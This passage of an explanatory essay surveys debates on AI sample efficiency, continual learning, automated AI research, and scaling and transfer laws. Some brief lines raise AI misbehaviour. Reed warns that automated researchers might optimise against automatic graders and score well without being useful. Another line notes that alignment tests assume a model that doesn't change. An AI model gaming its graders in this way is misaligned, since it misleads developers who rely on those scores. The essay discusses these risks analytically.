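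Long contexts also need a lot of memory. Patel calculates that Meta's Llama 3 70B stores an extra 320 kilobytes for every token in its context. A million tokens would take 320 gigabytes per user session, more than twice the 140 gigabytes needed for the model's parameters. Newer designs use less memory. Amodei regards context length as an engineering problem of training models on longer texts and finding the memory to run them. Patel answered that users report worse performance as contexts get very long. Amodei explained that a model may do worse at lengths it wasn't trained on.

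In his late June essay, Patel takes that explanation as a hint that RL doesn't generalise very far. If skills learned on short tasks don't carry over to long ones, he asks, why would office exercises prepare a model to build a business? He admits he may be reading too much into the remark. Trouble with unusually long texts is a narrow failure that developers can train away, and it is weak evidence about whether judgement carries over from one kind of work to another.

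A commenter on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* also argues that a longer context won't help if in-context learning only recombines ideas a model already has. This would seriously limit a scientist who needs a really new idea, but it would matter much less for an assistant learning how one office files its invoices.

Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two, but that AI could earn trillions of dollars without it. In another interview that month, he told the columnist Ross Douthat that he was sceptical that AI necessarily needs it, and said that leaving it out might be one way to keep AI safe. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) gives a reason for caution: many methods for testing and aligning AI assume a model that doesn't change.

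Others hold the view more firmly. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the path AI is on. Transformer quotes his prediction that further scaling will produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". Zvi thinks that models would have transformed the economy even if they had stayed at their mid-2025 level, because people would have reorganised their work around what the models could do.

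Zvi also offers practical answers to the complaints in Patel's first essay. Patel could start each session with examples of paragraphs he had rewritten, so that the model would pick up his style at once. When a coding agent keeps undoing an improvement, the programmer could explain the improvement in a code comment, which the agent will read next time, though Zvi hadn't checked whether this worked. In response to the saxophone analogy, he points out that someone teaching a language model can supply hundreds of thousands of words of notes and send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as often as she likes. These methods should preserve a good deal of what a model learns in a session, but the user still has to notice what is worth writing down, which a good employee would do unprompted.

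### Jobs made of new problems

Training for common tasks leaves out whatever is new each day. Patel says that how much it leaves out depends more on the nature of jobs than on AI. Zvi thinks most hours of white-collar work are not so special, and that Patel's own work is unusually hard to automate because he is unusually good at it. He suggests that a model could pass problems it can't handle to a supervisor, as employees do. The model would have to recognise those problems, and a person would still have to be involved. Neither Patel nor Zvi measures how much work is new in this sense.

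Amodei distinguishes milestones that people often conflate. He says AI could write 90% of the lines of code, or do all of today's software engineering tasks, without putting engineers out of work, because they could move on to new tasks such as managing AI. He expects demand for software engineers to fall by 90% eventually, but much later on the same path.

By late June 2026, Patel had moved partway towards this view. He still called it an open question whether RL alone would generalise to the rest of human work, but he expected it to produce agents competent enough to start on unfamiliar projects and learn from them. In the scenario he described for the end of 2027, an agent might work alongside a user for a week, after which the user approves or rejects the result. If the user approves, the developer trains the original model to make the same predictions the agent made with the whole week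 in its context. This method, called on-policy self-distillation, needs no automatic score for the task and gives the model a correction at every token. It would turn what the agent had learned from its context into a lasting change in the model's parameters. Amodei thinks AI may not need this step.

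## The view that automated research will find the efficient learner

On a third view, AI does need to learn more efficiently before it can do most jobs, but people don't have to work out how. In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel describes this as the AI companies' own plan for jobs full of new problems. The companies would automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, defends a version of this view in the September 2026 essay on data bottlenecks. He treats efficient learning as a product of very fast AI progress, so in his view its absence today is no reason to expect slow progress.

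### Three phases

Davidson expects three phases, with some overlap. In the first, companies keep scaling up current methods until AI matches people at AI research. In the second, a software intelligence explosion, AI improves its own algorithms inside data centres and finds one that learns from as little data as a person does, or less. By then it might be a superb researcher but know very little about other work, such as running a warehouse. In the third, AI uses the new algorithm to learn thousands of occupations.

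Davidson concedes that poor transfer could delay the first phase considerably. Companies have plenty of code to train on but much less data that demonstrates research taste, meaning good judgement about which experiments are worth running. Skills learned through RL still seem to transfer only modestly from one task to another. If that doesn't change, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build RL environments for most parts of AI research. They can at least see exactly where a model fails, because the work is their own. But Davidson's argument is mainly about what happens once AI research is automated, and someone could accept all of it and still think that automation is far off.

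For the second phase, he suggests several ways to reach human-level sample efficiency. One is a better algorithm for training from scratch, though he is unsure about this because it is unclear how much more sample-efficient language-model training has become. Another is much stronger in-context learning. He thinks this would require "neuralese", in which a model keeps its working notes as internal numerical states instead of words, so that it can form new concepts on the job. A model could also generate its own practice material. If it practises on 10,000 invented variations of one real invoice, it has still used only one piece of real-world data, which is hard to get. Automated researchers could also search for an entirely new approach. Davidson expects some combination to succeed, since the human brain proves that such efficiency is possible and the explosion would compress many years of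 research into one.

Researchers also disagree about whether automated research would cause an intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that automated research could speed itself up enough to overcome diminishing returns. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this plausible but uncertain, partly because some software improvements may require larger training runs.

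### Whether a slow learner can invent a fast one

The plan might be circular. A commenter on the newsletter version of Forethought's essay suspects that an intelligence explosion can't start until AI has roughly human sample efficiency. Research taste has to keep up with a changing field, and a researcher who needs thousands of examples of each new idea will fall behind. Davidson addresses a similar objection in a footnote. He thinks AI could match human researchers overall while remaining bad at the parts of the job for which little data exists. It would get through those parts by checking constantly and deliberating for a very long time, and make up the lost time on other parts by working faster and running many copies. In practice, people would keep doing the parts that AI is bad at. He expects progress to slow, but not stop, when AI invents methods that its training data don't cover.

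Patel debated the question with Ryan Greenblatt in a 2026 episode of Patel's podcast, *Ryan Greenblatt*. Greenblatt pointed out that developers can turn much of AI research into small tasks with automatic scores, such as training a small language model to a fixed error rate as quickly as possible. Patel added an example about sample efficiency. A developer could ask a model to build, by any method, a second model that improves as it replays the same video game. Finding a better learner would then be an ordinary RL task.

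Greenblatt expects skills from such small tasks to transfer to full-scale AI research fairly well, "but not amazing". Patel worried that a new way of learning might require an invention comparable to group theory, and that AI had settled specific mathematical conjectures without inventing anything of that sort. Greenblatt replied that machine learning is much shallower than mathematics, that its big ideas are quick to explain, and that AI mostly lacks a feel for the details of experiments. He thinks that if developers had got enough of those details right, they could have got interesting results by training GPT-3 to reason with RL years before anyone made the method work.

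That example also counts against Greenblatt to some extent. As he said, more computing power helps researchers get results even when their implementation is slightly wrong, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without much more of it. Still, Patel, who had long been sceptical, came away thinking that several years' worth of progress in one year was plausible.

### Whether learning algorithms transfer

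Even if automated researchers find an algorithm that learns programming and mathematics from very few examples, the third phase also requires it to learn insurance and logistics from very few examples. Davidson accepts that trained networks transfer badly, but says that learning algorithms developed in one field usually work very well in others. His three main examples are AlphaZero, the transformer and human learning.

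AlphaZero's training procedure mastered chess and Go, but both games have exact rules and a definite winner, and the program needed millions of games against itself to learn each one. Its ability to become very good eventually carried over between games. Davidson's argument requires an algorithm whose sample efficiency carries over, and AlphaZero had little sample efficiency to begin with. The news site Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of self-driving cars, whose developers took a similar approach. Their work has taken decades because safety and practical constraints limit how fast a car can learn from each round of driving.

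The transformer, which its inventors built for text, also works for images, audio and robot control. This is a much bigger leap than from chess to Go. However, a network design is only one part of a learning algorithm, and the transformer didn't make robots learn quickly. Patel notes in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that even millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work.

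Human learning is better evidence because, as Sutskever also points out, people learn from little data even in fields their ancestors never encountered. Davidson's example is string theory. But human learning is a single case, and people have had a long time to adapt their work to the way they learn. They invented the notation, wrote the textbooks and divided work into jobs that a person can learn. Work that people couldn't learn never became an occupation. A machine that learns differently might be less suited to human jobs.

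Davidson's examples also have a selection problem, because they are famous successes. Few people outside a field hear of a method that works well on one problem there and nowhere else. Estimating how often learning algorithms transfer would require counting the promising ones that didn't, and Davidson offers no such count. He limits his claim to algorithms that don't look highly specialised to their first domain, but that is easier to judge in hindsight. So his examples show that wide transfer is possible, but not that it is usual. That may be enough for his plan, since automated researchers could try a great many algorithms and need only one that transfers and some way to recognise it.

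### Testing algorithms on unfamiliar software

Davidson proposes recognising an efficient learner by developing algorithms on one set of digital tasks and then measuring how quickly they learn very different ones. Researchers might start with programming and mathematics, then try general computer use, the online game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and convoluted government IT systems. They would revise the algorithms and repeat the process until one transferred well, checking performance on a few real-world tasks along the way. Davidson thinks AI companies are in a far stronger position than evolution, which never selected for human learning that worked outside its original setting.

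This is a sensible test, but repeating it makes it less reliable. Suppose researchers try 1,000 poor algorithms on the same unfamiliar tasks, and each has a 1% chance of passing by luck. About ten will pass. The researchers could guard against this by keeping some tasks back for a single final check.

A harder problem is that even digital tasks that look different have a lot in common. A computer can restart them, run them quickly and usually score the result. An algorithm that masters both World of Warcraft and accounting software might still struggle to learn from contract negotiations, which happen once and whose outcome may not be clear for a year. Davidson describes real-world work as "one further step" after the large gaps between digital tasks. That seems fair for office work with quick feedback, but much less so for work like contract negotiations.

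### The Goodhart Singularity

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI can't become superintelligent at most things inside a data centre, however good it gets at AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Reed expects an isolated AI to keep improving on its own tests but perform disappointingly outside the laboratory.

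Reed starts from the claim that models become good at the tasks they are trained on. Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to fix one failure in a leading model. Reed sees no reason for this piecemeal process to end suddenly when AI research is automated. If RL does generalise widely, he would have expected companies to show it by now.

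Reed says that for most tasks there is nothing to practise on. The web is full of code, which is the programmer's actual work, but it has only advice and commentary on raising investment or negotiating with an armed group. He compares learning from this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess. He says Claude can write persuasively about strategy in the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. He guesses that without the internet, getting AI to program well would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. In his view, most occupations are in that position today. A more efficient learner gets more out of each example, so its efficiency doesn't help with tasks that have no examples.

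Reed doubts that AI could simulate the missing experience, because AI researchers can't score a task that they don't yet understand. Even in programming, he reports, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test made from real software problems. He also borrows an idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Customers reveal what they want by what they buy, so that information doesn't exist for a simulator to use before a product goes on sale. Reed gives the example of Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game. He spends weeks planning for it, but his plans are usually useless within five minutes because the other players don't do what he imagined.

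One reply is that AI could leave the data centre knowing little and learn quickly once outside. Reed answers that researchers couldn't tell which continual-learning algorithm was best without a varied set of real problems to test the candidates on, which he says evolution had.

Much of this is compatible with Davidson's account. Davidson also thinks that AI would begin the third phase without data on most jobs, which is why he wants an algorithm that can learn them quickly. The examples Reed says are missing will exist once someone records the work or the AI attempts it. A new employee hasn't practised the job in advance either. Davidson and Reed disagree mainly about whether digital tasks are varied enough to identify a good algorithm. Reed asks too much by requiring a perfect one, since a learner as quick as an ordinary new employee would be enough to begin with. The SWE-Bench figure shows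 that automatic grades are inflated, but they are still informative if the maintainers would accept more than half of the solutions. However, automated researchers could optimise much harder against such grades than anyone does now, and so find more ways to score well without being useful.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Ryan Greenblatt* (2026) rejects Reed's starting point, which Patel has largely shared. It argues that asking which skills developers will have data for is the wrong question even about current AI. Whether this is right depends on how much training on some tasks helps with others.

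Reed credits Patel with the idea that an intelligence explosion would have to be "broadly deployed", because AI would become superintelligent by pooling what its copies learned at work. If Patel and Reed are right, firms that are slow to adopt AI would delay superintelligence, whereas in Davidson's account they would delay only the automation of their own work, because the intelligence explosion would already have happened. Transformer puts the timeline at months for Davidson's camp and perhaps five years, twenty or longer for Patel and Reed's.

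### Getting data from workplaces

Even a very efficient learner needs some experience of each job. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head-mounted cameras, AI would have about 300 years of experience within four months. If a person takes two years to learn the job, those recordings would be enough for a learner that needed up to 150 times as much experience as a person. They would be far too little for one that needed a million times as much, Patel's rough figure for current training. The four-month estimate therefore depends on the second phase having succeeded, although the learner need not be as efficient as a person.

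Recordings also show only what a worker did, not what would have happened if they had done something else. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the work, the first attempt to train on the results would fail, and such setbacks could add up to several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds RL environments, told the site that human expertise is already the main constraint. To train models to resist prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), he needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and there are few good ones to hire. These are reasonable objections to current methods, but a learner that could watch and ask questions like an apprentice would avoid some of them. Davidson agrees that to learn skills only one person has, such a learner would have to follow that person around, which is slower.

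Firms may also refuse to take part. A company's private data may keep it ahead of its competitors, and an AI company that trained on that data could sell the resulting model to all of them. Davidson acknowledges that refusal is the norm today, when AI companies win business customers by promising never to train on their data. He thinks a high enough price would change this. If AI can create far more value from the data across the whole economy than the firm could alone, the AI company can offer more than the firm's expected future profits, perhaps paid in shares.

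Such a sale might fail because executives want to go on running their company or overestimate what its data are worth. In a footnote, Forethought also gives an example in which the sale fails even though everyone behaves rationally. Three companies supply the bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches and earn $1 each. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company now controls the one scarce ingredient and takes $4. An equal split of the $9 gives each company $3, so each would rather be the one that holds out, and if two hold out, the deal fails. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is. It requires each company to have something that the AI company can't get elsewhere, which is more likely in chipmaking than in bookkeeping, where thousands of firms keep similar records.

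AI companies can also pay workers directly instead of going through their employers. OpenAI reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at about $150 an hour, to build financial models as training examples. At that rate, four months of full-time work by 1,000 people would cost about $100 million. That is a small price for automating an occupation with a million workers, but far too much for one with a few hundred. Former employees can demonstrate general skills, but they can't legally hand over a firm's customer files. Reed suggests that AI companies might instead build their own factories or take over whole lines of business, which he expects to be slow and very expensive.

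Davidson has more confidence in exclusive deals, in which an AI company trains a model on one firm's data and only that firm can use it. This removes firms' main reason to refuse, but it gives up most of the data. In four months, an insurer with 20 claims handlers would collect less than seven years of experience, instead of 300. Firms are most likely to accept this arrangement, but it also most needs a learner close to human efficiency.

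Firms might not trust an AI company to keep such an agreement, and employees might resist training their replacements. Davidson doubts that the law would be a serious obstacle outside heavily regulated industries, because firms already store sensitive data with cloud providers and the training could take place on the firms' own systems. He expects competition to overcome the remaining resistance, since a firm that held out would soon face rivals using AI. He guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion. Tax offices and public hospitals face much less competitive pressure.

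## How large the gap between human and machine learning is

At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a person who is awake for 16 hours a day hears and reads about 210 million words by the age of 18. He rounds this to 200 million tokens in his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human figure, and 200 trillion is a million times as much. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion, which are 75,000 and 200,000 times the human figure.

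People and language models end up with very different skills, however. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, points out that even a poor language model from 2024 knows about far more subjects than any one person. Some of the trillions of tokens go toward that breadth, so the ratio overstates how much more text a model would need to learn what an eighteen-year-old knows.

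### What the senses add

People also learn by looking and touching. An essay on the forum LessWrong, which argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, estimates how much information reaches a child through the eyes. Each eye has about a million nerve fibres running to the brain. Measurements in guinea pigs suggest each fibre carries about 10 bits a second, and the essay adds only a fifth for the second eye because the two views overlap. That makes 12 million bits a second, or $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ bits over the 200 million seconds a child is awake before turning 12. A text corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits per token, contains $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ bits. On this estimate, the child has received 15 times as much information as a model trained on that corpus.

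The calculation leaves out whatever a reader could have predicted in text, but it counts most of the repetition in what a child sees. It credits a child with 12 million bits a second even during an hour spent looking at the same bedroom wall. Gwern calls the raw rate "meaningless" for this reason. Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, including through the senses, while the LessWrong figure for sight alone up to age 12 is equivalent to 600 trillion. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least several hundred, so this kind of arithmetic can't settle whether the child or the model has had more data.

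People who lack a sense provide better evidence. In a reply to the essay, Byrnes notes that blind and even deafblind people are about as capable as anyone else, except at things that directly require the missing sense. Byrnes recalls that vision makes up more than 99% of the sensory data that reach the brain, so someone blind from birth would be at an enormous disadvantage if the amount of data made people intelligent. Patel makes the same argument and adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words.

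The strength of the evidence from blind children depends on how much information the other senses provide. The LessWrong essay guesses that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of one's own movements together provide about as much as sight, in which case a blind child loses only half the total. Nobody grows up without any senses, so the evidence can't rule out that some bodily experience is essential. But it makes it unlikely that people can learn language from so few words because they have seen so much. Experience with AI also supports this conclusion, since according to Gwern, training models on images as well as text has not greatly changed how fast they improve with more data.

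### What evolution supplies

Another common objection is that evolution has already done a person's pretraining. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold the results. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it fits into 750 megabytes at two bits per letter. (Patel says 3 gigabytes, which allows a full byte per letter.) A model with 5 trillion parameters, his guess for a leading one, takes up 5 terabytes at one byte per parameter, nearly 7,000 times as much. Only 1–2% of the genome codes for proteins. Patel concludes that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good goals for it to pursue, and that each person still has to learn the equivalent of a model's parameters.

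This is a good argument that people don't inherit a large amount of knowledge. But a prior can be very short and still save a lot of learning, and people also acquire priors in childhood that they bring to every later task. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much such priors help. They built a simple game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They then changed the game's appearance or controls without changing the shortest route to the door. They recruited 120 people for each version and told them only what the controls were.

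| Version of the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 |
| Whole game turned on its side | about 3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Objects replaced by plain coloured blocks | 4.3 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of the enemy | 6.1 |
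| No two platforms or ladders that look alike | 7.6 |
| Decoy blocks that hide where the objects are | 7.7 |
| All the visual cues hidden together | about 20 |

In the last version, players died 40 times on average instead of about three, and moved almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay. Knowing what a ladder is for helped players less than much more general assumptions did, such as that a distinct object is worth investigating and that similar-looking things behave alike.

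Dubey and colleagues also tested an RL agent, on a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it. People finished the smaller game in under a minute with about 3,000 key inputs, while the agent needed about 4 million. When the researchers replaced the pictures with unfamiliar textures, people took twice as long and the agent still needed about 4 million inputs. So people's knowledge explains part of their advantage, but probably not all of it. People who played the full game without visual cues played for 20 minutes. At 3,000 inputs a minute, they made about 60,000 inputs, less than a sixtieth of what the agent needed for an easier game.

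That remainder still partly reflects prior knowledge, not just the human learning algorithm, because even those players knew that things fall and that games have goals. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they found the game extremely hard themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. The comparison also used an older agent, and newer ones beat average human scores on many Atari games after two hours of play. A commenter on the LessWrong essay cites research in which a learner with hand-coded general assumptions about objects, physics and goals learned Atari-style games nearly as quickly as people do.

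The agent's results show that a useful prior can be compact. Standard RL methods hadn't come close to solving the small game after 10 million steps, but the agent with an extra reward for curiosity solved it. That agent took nearly twice as long when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its type of network, whose design assumes that similar patterns mean similar things. Both the curiosity reward and the network design take little code, and the genome's 750 megabytes could hold a great many such rules. The genome's size therefore shows what kind of help evolution could have given, but puts no useful limit on how much data that help saved.

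### Models trained on a child's share of text

Researchers can also make the comparison fairer by training a model on no more words than a child gets. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words, roughly what a child has encountered by age 13, or to 10 million in a harder category. Its main grammar test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point. The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

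*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, September 2026) reviewed the results. The best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people score about 90%. So a model can get most of the way to human performance on common grammar with about as many words as a child encounters. The trillions of extra tokens must mostly improve other abilities.

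Models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear but still master. To turn "the boy who is singing is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. A learner that followed the simpler rule of moving the first "is" would say "is the boy who singing is happy?" Bazin and colleagues report that models hardly beat chance on forming questions, and that training on 50 million words instead of 10 million didn't help. Several studies suggest that children process sentences like adults by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

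Even this comparison favours the models in one respect, because most of them go through their training text several times, while a child hears each sentence once. The 2025 edition introduced a limit of ten passes, so a model in the larger category can still process a billion words. Children have the advantage of hearing speech alongside gestures and visible objects, which a text-only model never gets. Making the text more childlike has had no consistent effect. Bazin and colleagues found that models trained on transcripts of conversations with children scored about the same on the main test as models trained on Wikipedia. Gwern lists BabyLM as a case where networks learn from small data roughly as well as people. The scores support this for everyday grammar but contradict it for rarer constructions.

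*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers wanted to replace some of their tests with simple prompts, but found that models trained on as little text as the challenge allows don't reliably learn in context. It cites earlier research in which the internal mechanism for in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, or 12 to 25 times what a person hears and reads by adulthood. Training on a large corpus therefore also gives a model the ability to learn quickly later on.

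### Whether a larger model would need less data

Larger models learn more from each token, so the brain's size might explain why people need so little data. The brain has something like 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If one synapse counts as one parameter, which is very uncertain, the brain is 15 to 30 times the size of the largest current models. Scaling laws make it possible to work out how much this difference in size could explain.

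In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula to the results, known as the Chinchilla scaling law after a model they trained with its help:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

Here $L$ is the model's error in predicting new text, $N$ is its number of parameters and $D$ is its number of training tokens. $E$ is the error that would remain however large $N$ and $D$ became, and $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ are constants. The computation used in training is roughly proportional to $N \times D$. For a fixed amount of computation, the error is lowest when a slightly larger model with slightly less data would do no better, which happens when

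$$a\,\frac{A}{N^a} = b\,\frac{B}{D^b}$$

For such a compute-optimal model, the error from limited size is $b/a$ times the error from limited data. Its error above $E$ is therefore $(1 + b/a)\,B/D^b$. An infinitely large model has no error from limited size, so if it trains on $D'$ tokens, its error above $E$ is just $B/D'^b$. Setting the two equal gives the saving in data:

$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

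With the original constants, $a = 0.339$ and $b = 0.285$, the infinitely large model needs 8.5 times less data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed most of the data from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The corrected constants, 0.348 and 0.366, give a factor of 7.1. Both results are close to the factor of about 10 that Patel uses to argue that size can't explain human learning. The saving is small because limited size causes only about half of a compute-optimal model's avoidable error, so removing that half can offset only a limited cut in data. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens would shrink to 5.6 trillion, still 28,000 times a person's 200 million words.

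Patel assumes a compute-optimal model, which has about 20 training tokens per parameter. Developers often train smaller models on up to 2,000 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. Limited size causes most of such a model's error, so under the corrected formula, infinite size would reduce the data it needs by a factor of about 160. Patel also counts only words as human training data. If people are also credited with 100 billion tokens of sensory experience, which is within his own estimate, the 5.6 trillion tokens are only 56 times as much, less than the 160-fold saving. His conclusion that size can't close the gap therefore depends heavily on the evidence from blind and deaf people that sensory experience doesn't explain it.

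The formula may also fail for a brain, which is far outside the range of the data used to fit it. Hoffmann and colleagues used models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. If synapses count as parameters and words as tokens, a brain with 150 trillion synapses and 200 million words has 750,000 parameters per token, compared with 0.05 for a compute-optimal model. Besiroglu and colleagues left out the five training runs with the fewest tokens per parameter because those runs had much higher errors than the formula predicted. If that pattern continued, increasing model size would save even less data than the derivation suggests.

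Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, attribute some of these failures to adding the two terms, which makes the benefit of extra data the same for a small model as for a large one. They found that this assumption causes the largest errors when a model is very large or very small for its data. Their alternative raises the sum of the two terms to a power below one, which predicts such cases better. The extra power doesn't change where the best balance lies, so the same derivation works with their constants and gives savings between 2.6 and 8.6, depending on which training runs they fitted.

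Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested the question more directly. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, the same as Patel's figure for a person, with no limit on computation. With the usual training settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it overfitted, meaning that it learned accidental details of its training text. Penalizing large parameters up to 30 times more strongly than usual prevented the overfitting, and performance then kept improving with size. But by their fitted formula, going from 1.4 billion parameters to infinity would reduce the error by only about 0.035, from roughly 3.47 to 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models helped more. They estimate that the standard recipe would need about five times as much data to match infinitely many,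 infinitely large models combined in this way.

The largest models in these experiments are still about 100,000 times smaller than the brain, and the experiments show that the benefit of size depends on how developers train the models. Gwern speculates that training enormous models on small, carefully chosen datasets, with far larger parameter updates than usual, would make them generalise much as people do and put them on a different curve from the models in these experiments. The brain's size may therefore still matter a great deal, but only when combined with a training method that nobody has yet shown to work at scale.

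### Learning to drive

Patel says that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and that even if the preceding 16 years count as training, this is at least a thousand to ten thousand times less data than Waymo and Tesla needed for their self-driving systems. According to the LessWrong essay, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves, and Tesla's system has driven 10 billion under its customers' supervision. At 30 miles an hour, that is 6.7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla. A sixteen-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours, so Waymo's total is about 70 times as large and Tesla's about 3,600 times. Tesla's ratio is within Patel's range, but Waymo's is only if its total includes the billions of miles it has driven in simulation.

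Mileage is also a poor measure of what the systems needed to learn. Much of it comes from cars that could already drive well enough to carry passengers. Self-driving taxis also have to meet a higher standard than new human drivers. A teenager with 20 hours of practice is much more likely to crash than an experienced driver and would not be acceptable as a taxi driver.

The LessWrong essay attributes much of the remaining gap to the limited memory of the car's computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has more than a thousand times as many, again counting each synapse as a parameter. If driving error follows a formula like Chinchilla's, a network with a fixed parameter count $N$ cannot get its error below $E + A/N^a$, however much data it trains on. As the required error approaches that floor, the amount of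 data needed grows without limit. A small network could therefore use up billions of miles of driving data even with a good learning algorithm.

Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving with all of a company's data. He instead imagines giving an existing general-purpose algorithm the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with unlimited videos and books, followed by 30 hours in a real car. He says it still wouldn't learn to drive as well as a person. If an existing algorithm could do that, he argues, a company would have used it instead of doing what Waymo and Tesla did. He doesn't think the size of the car's computer or the cost of training explains why no company has done so.

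The essay's reply gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years is less total experience than a sixteen-year-old has, but if the car drove around the clock, it would get several hundred times as much driving practice as the teenager. The proposed system would also need over a thousand times as much memory as Tesla's current hardware. Memory limits may well explain why Tesla's cars need so much data to become very reliable, but they don't explain why no larger system, free of those limits, has learned to drive from a few dozen hours of practice in a simulator.

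### The cost of one more skill

Most of these corrections make pretraining look less wasteful, because a new network has no childhood or evolutionary history to draw on and learns far more subjects than a person does. The corrections do less to answer Patel's complaint about how much work each additional skill takes, because a pretrained model already has its background knowledge. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts to write sample answers and scoring guides and to explain their reasoning. A person, by contrast, can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. As with Sutskever's example of programming, evolution can't have prepared people for that skill specifically.

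Patel doesn't compare a person and a pretrained model learning the same skill to the same standard. The number of experts a company hires also depends on how reliable its product has to be and how many variations of a task its customers will bring. A model can pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example in its prompt, so it can learn some new skills from very little data, at least until the session ends.

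AI models use so much data to learn a new skill partly because, until recently, developers had little reason to use less. Kim and colleagues continued training a pretrained model on mathematical text. By repeating the text and combining several models, they got better results from 4 billion tokens than the usual method got from 73 billion. But 4 billion tokens is still 20 times as many words as a person hears and reads by adulthood, and students learn the same subject from a shelf of textbooks.

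## Whether training on some tasks improves performance on others

Positive transfer reduces the amount of data a model needs to learn a new task, so researchers can measure it by the data saved.

### Transfer measured in data

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) measured this saving for transfer from English text to Python code. They pretrained models of many sizes on 24 billion characters of text, fine-tuned them on varying amounts of Python, and measured their error in predicting new Python code. They worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach that error if trained from scratch, and called this extra amount the effective data transferred, $D_T$. For one model with 40 million parameters, fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, $D_T$ was about 1,000 times that amount.

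When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\,\alpha}\,N^{\,\beta}$$

Here $D_F$ is the number of Python characters used in fine-tuning, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $k$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. For transfer from text to Python, $k$ is 19,000, $\alpha$ is 0.18 and $\beta$ is 0.38. A model ten times larger therefore gets $10^{0.38}$, or 2.4, times as much transferred data. Ten times as much Python raises it by a factor of only 1.5. (For the 40-million-parameter model, the formula gives a ratio of about 470 instead of 1,000, so it is only a rough guide to single cases.)

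Dividing $D_T$ by $D_F$ gives the number of characters of Python that each character of fine-tuning data is worth. This ratio falls by a factor of 6.6 each time the amount of Python grows tenfold, so pretraining helps most when data are scarce. This is encouraging for rare tasks like those of Patel's biologist, who could never supply more than a few examples.

According to the formula, a developer would need a model about 430 times larger to get ten times as much transferred data through size alone. Pretraining on data closer to Python helped more. When Hernandez and colleagues replaced half the text with code in other programming languages, $k$ rose elevenfold, $\alpha$ fell to 0.096 and $\beta$ stayed the same. With 300,000 characters of Python to fine-tune on, those constants give nearly four times as much transfer as text alone. Hernandez and colleagues had expected a larger gain, and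 they concluded that training on Python itself is much better than training on other programming languages.

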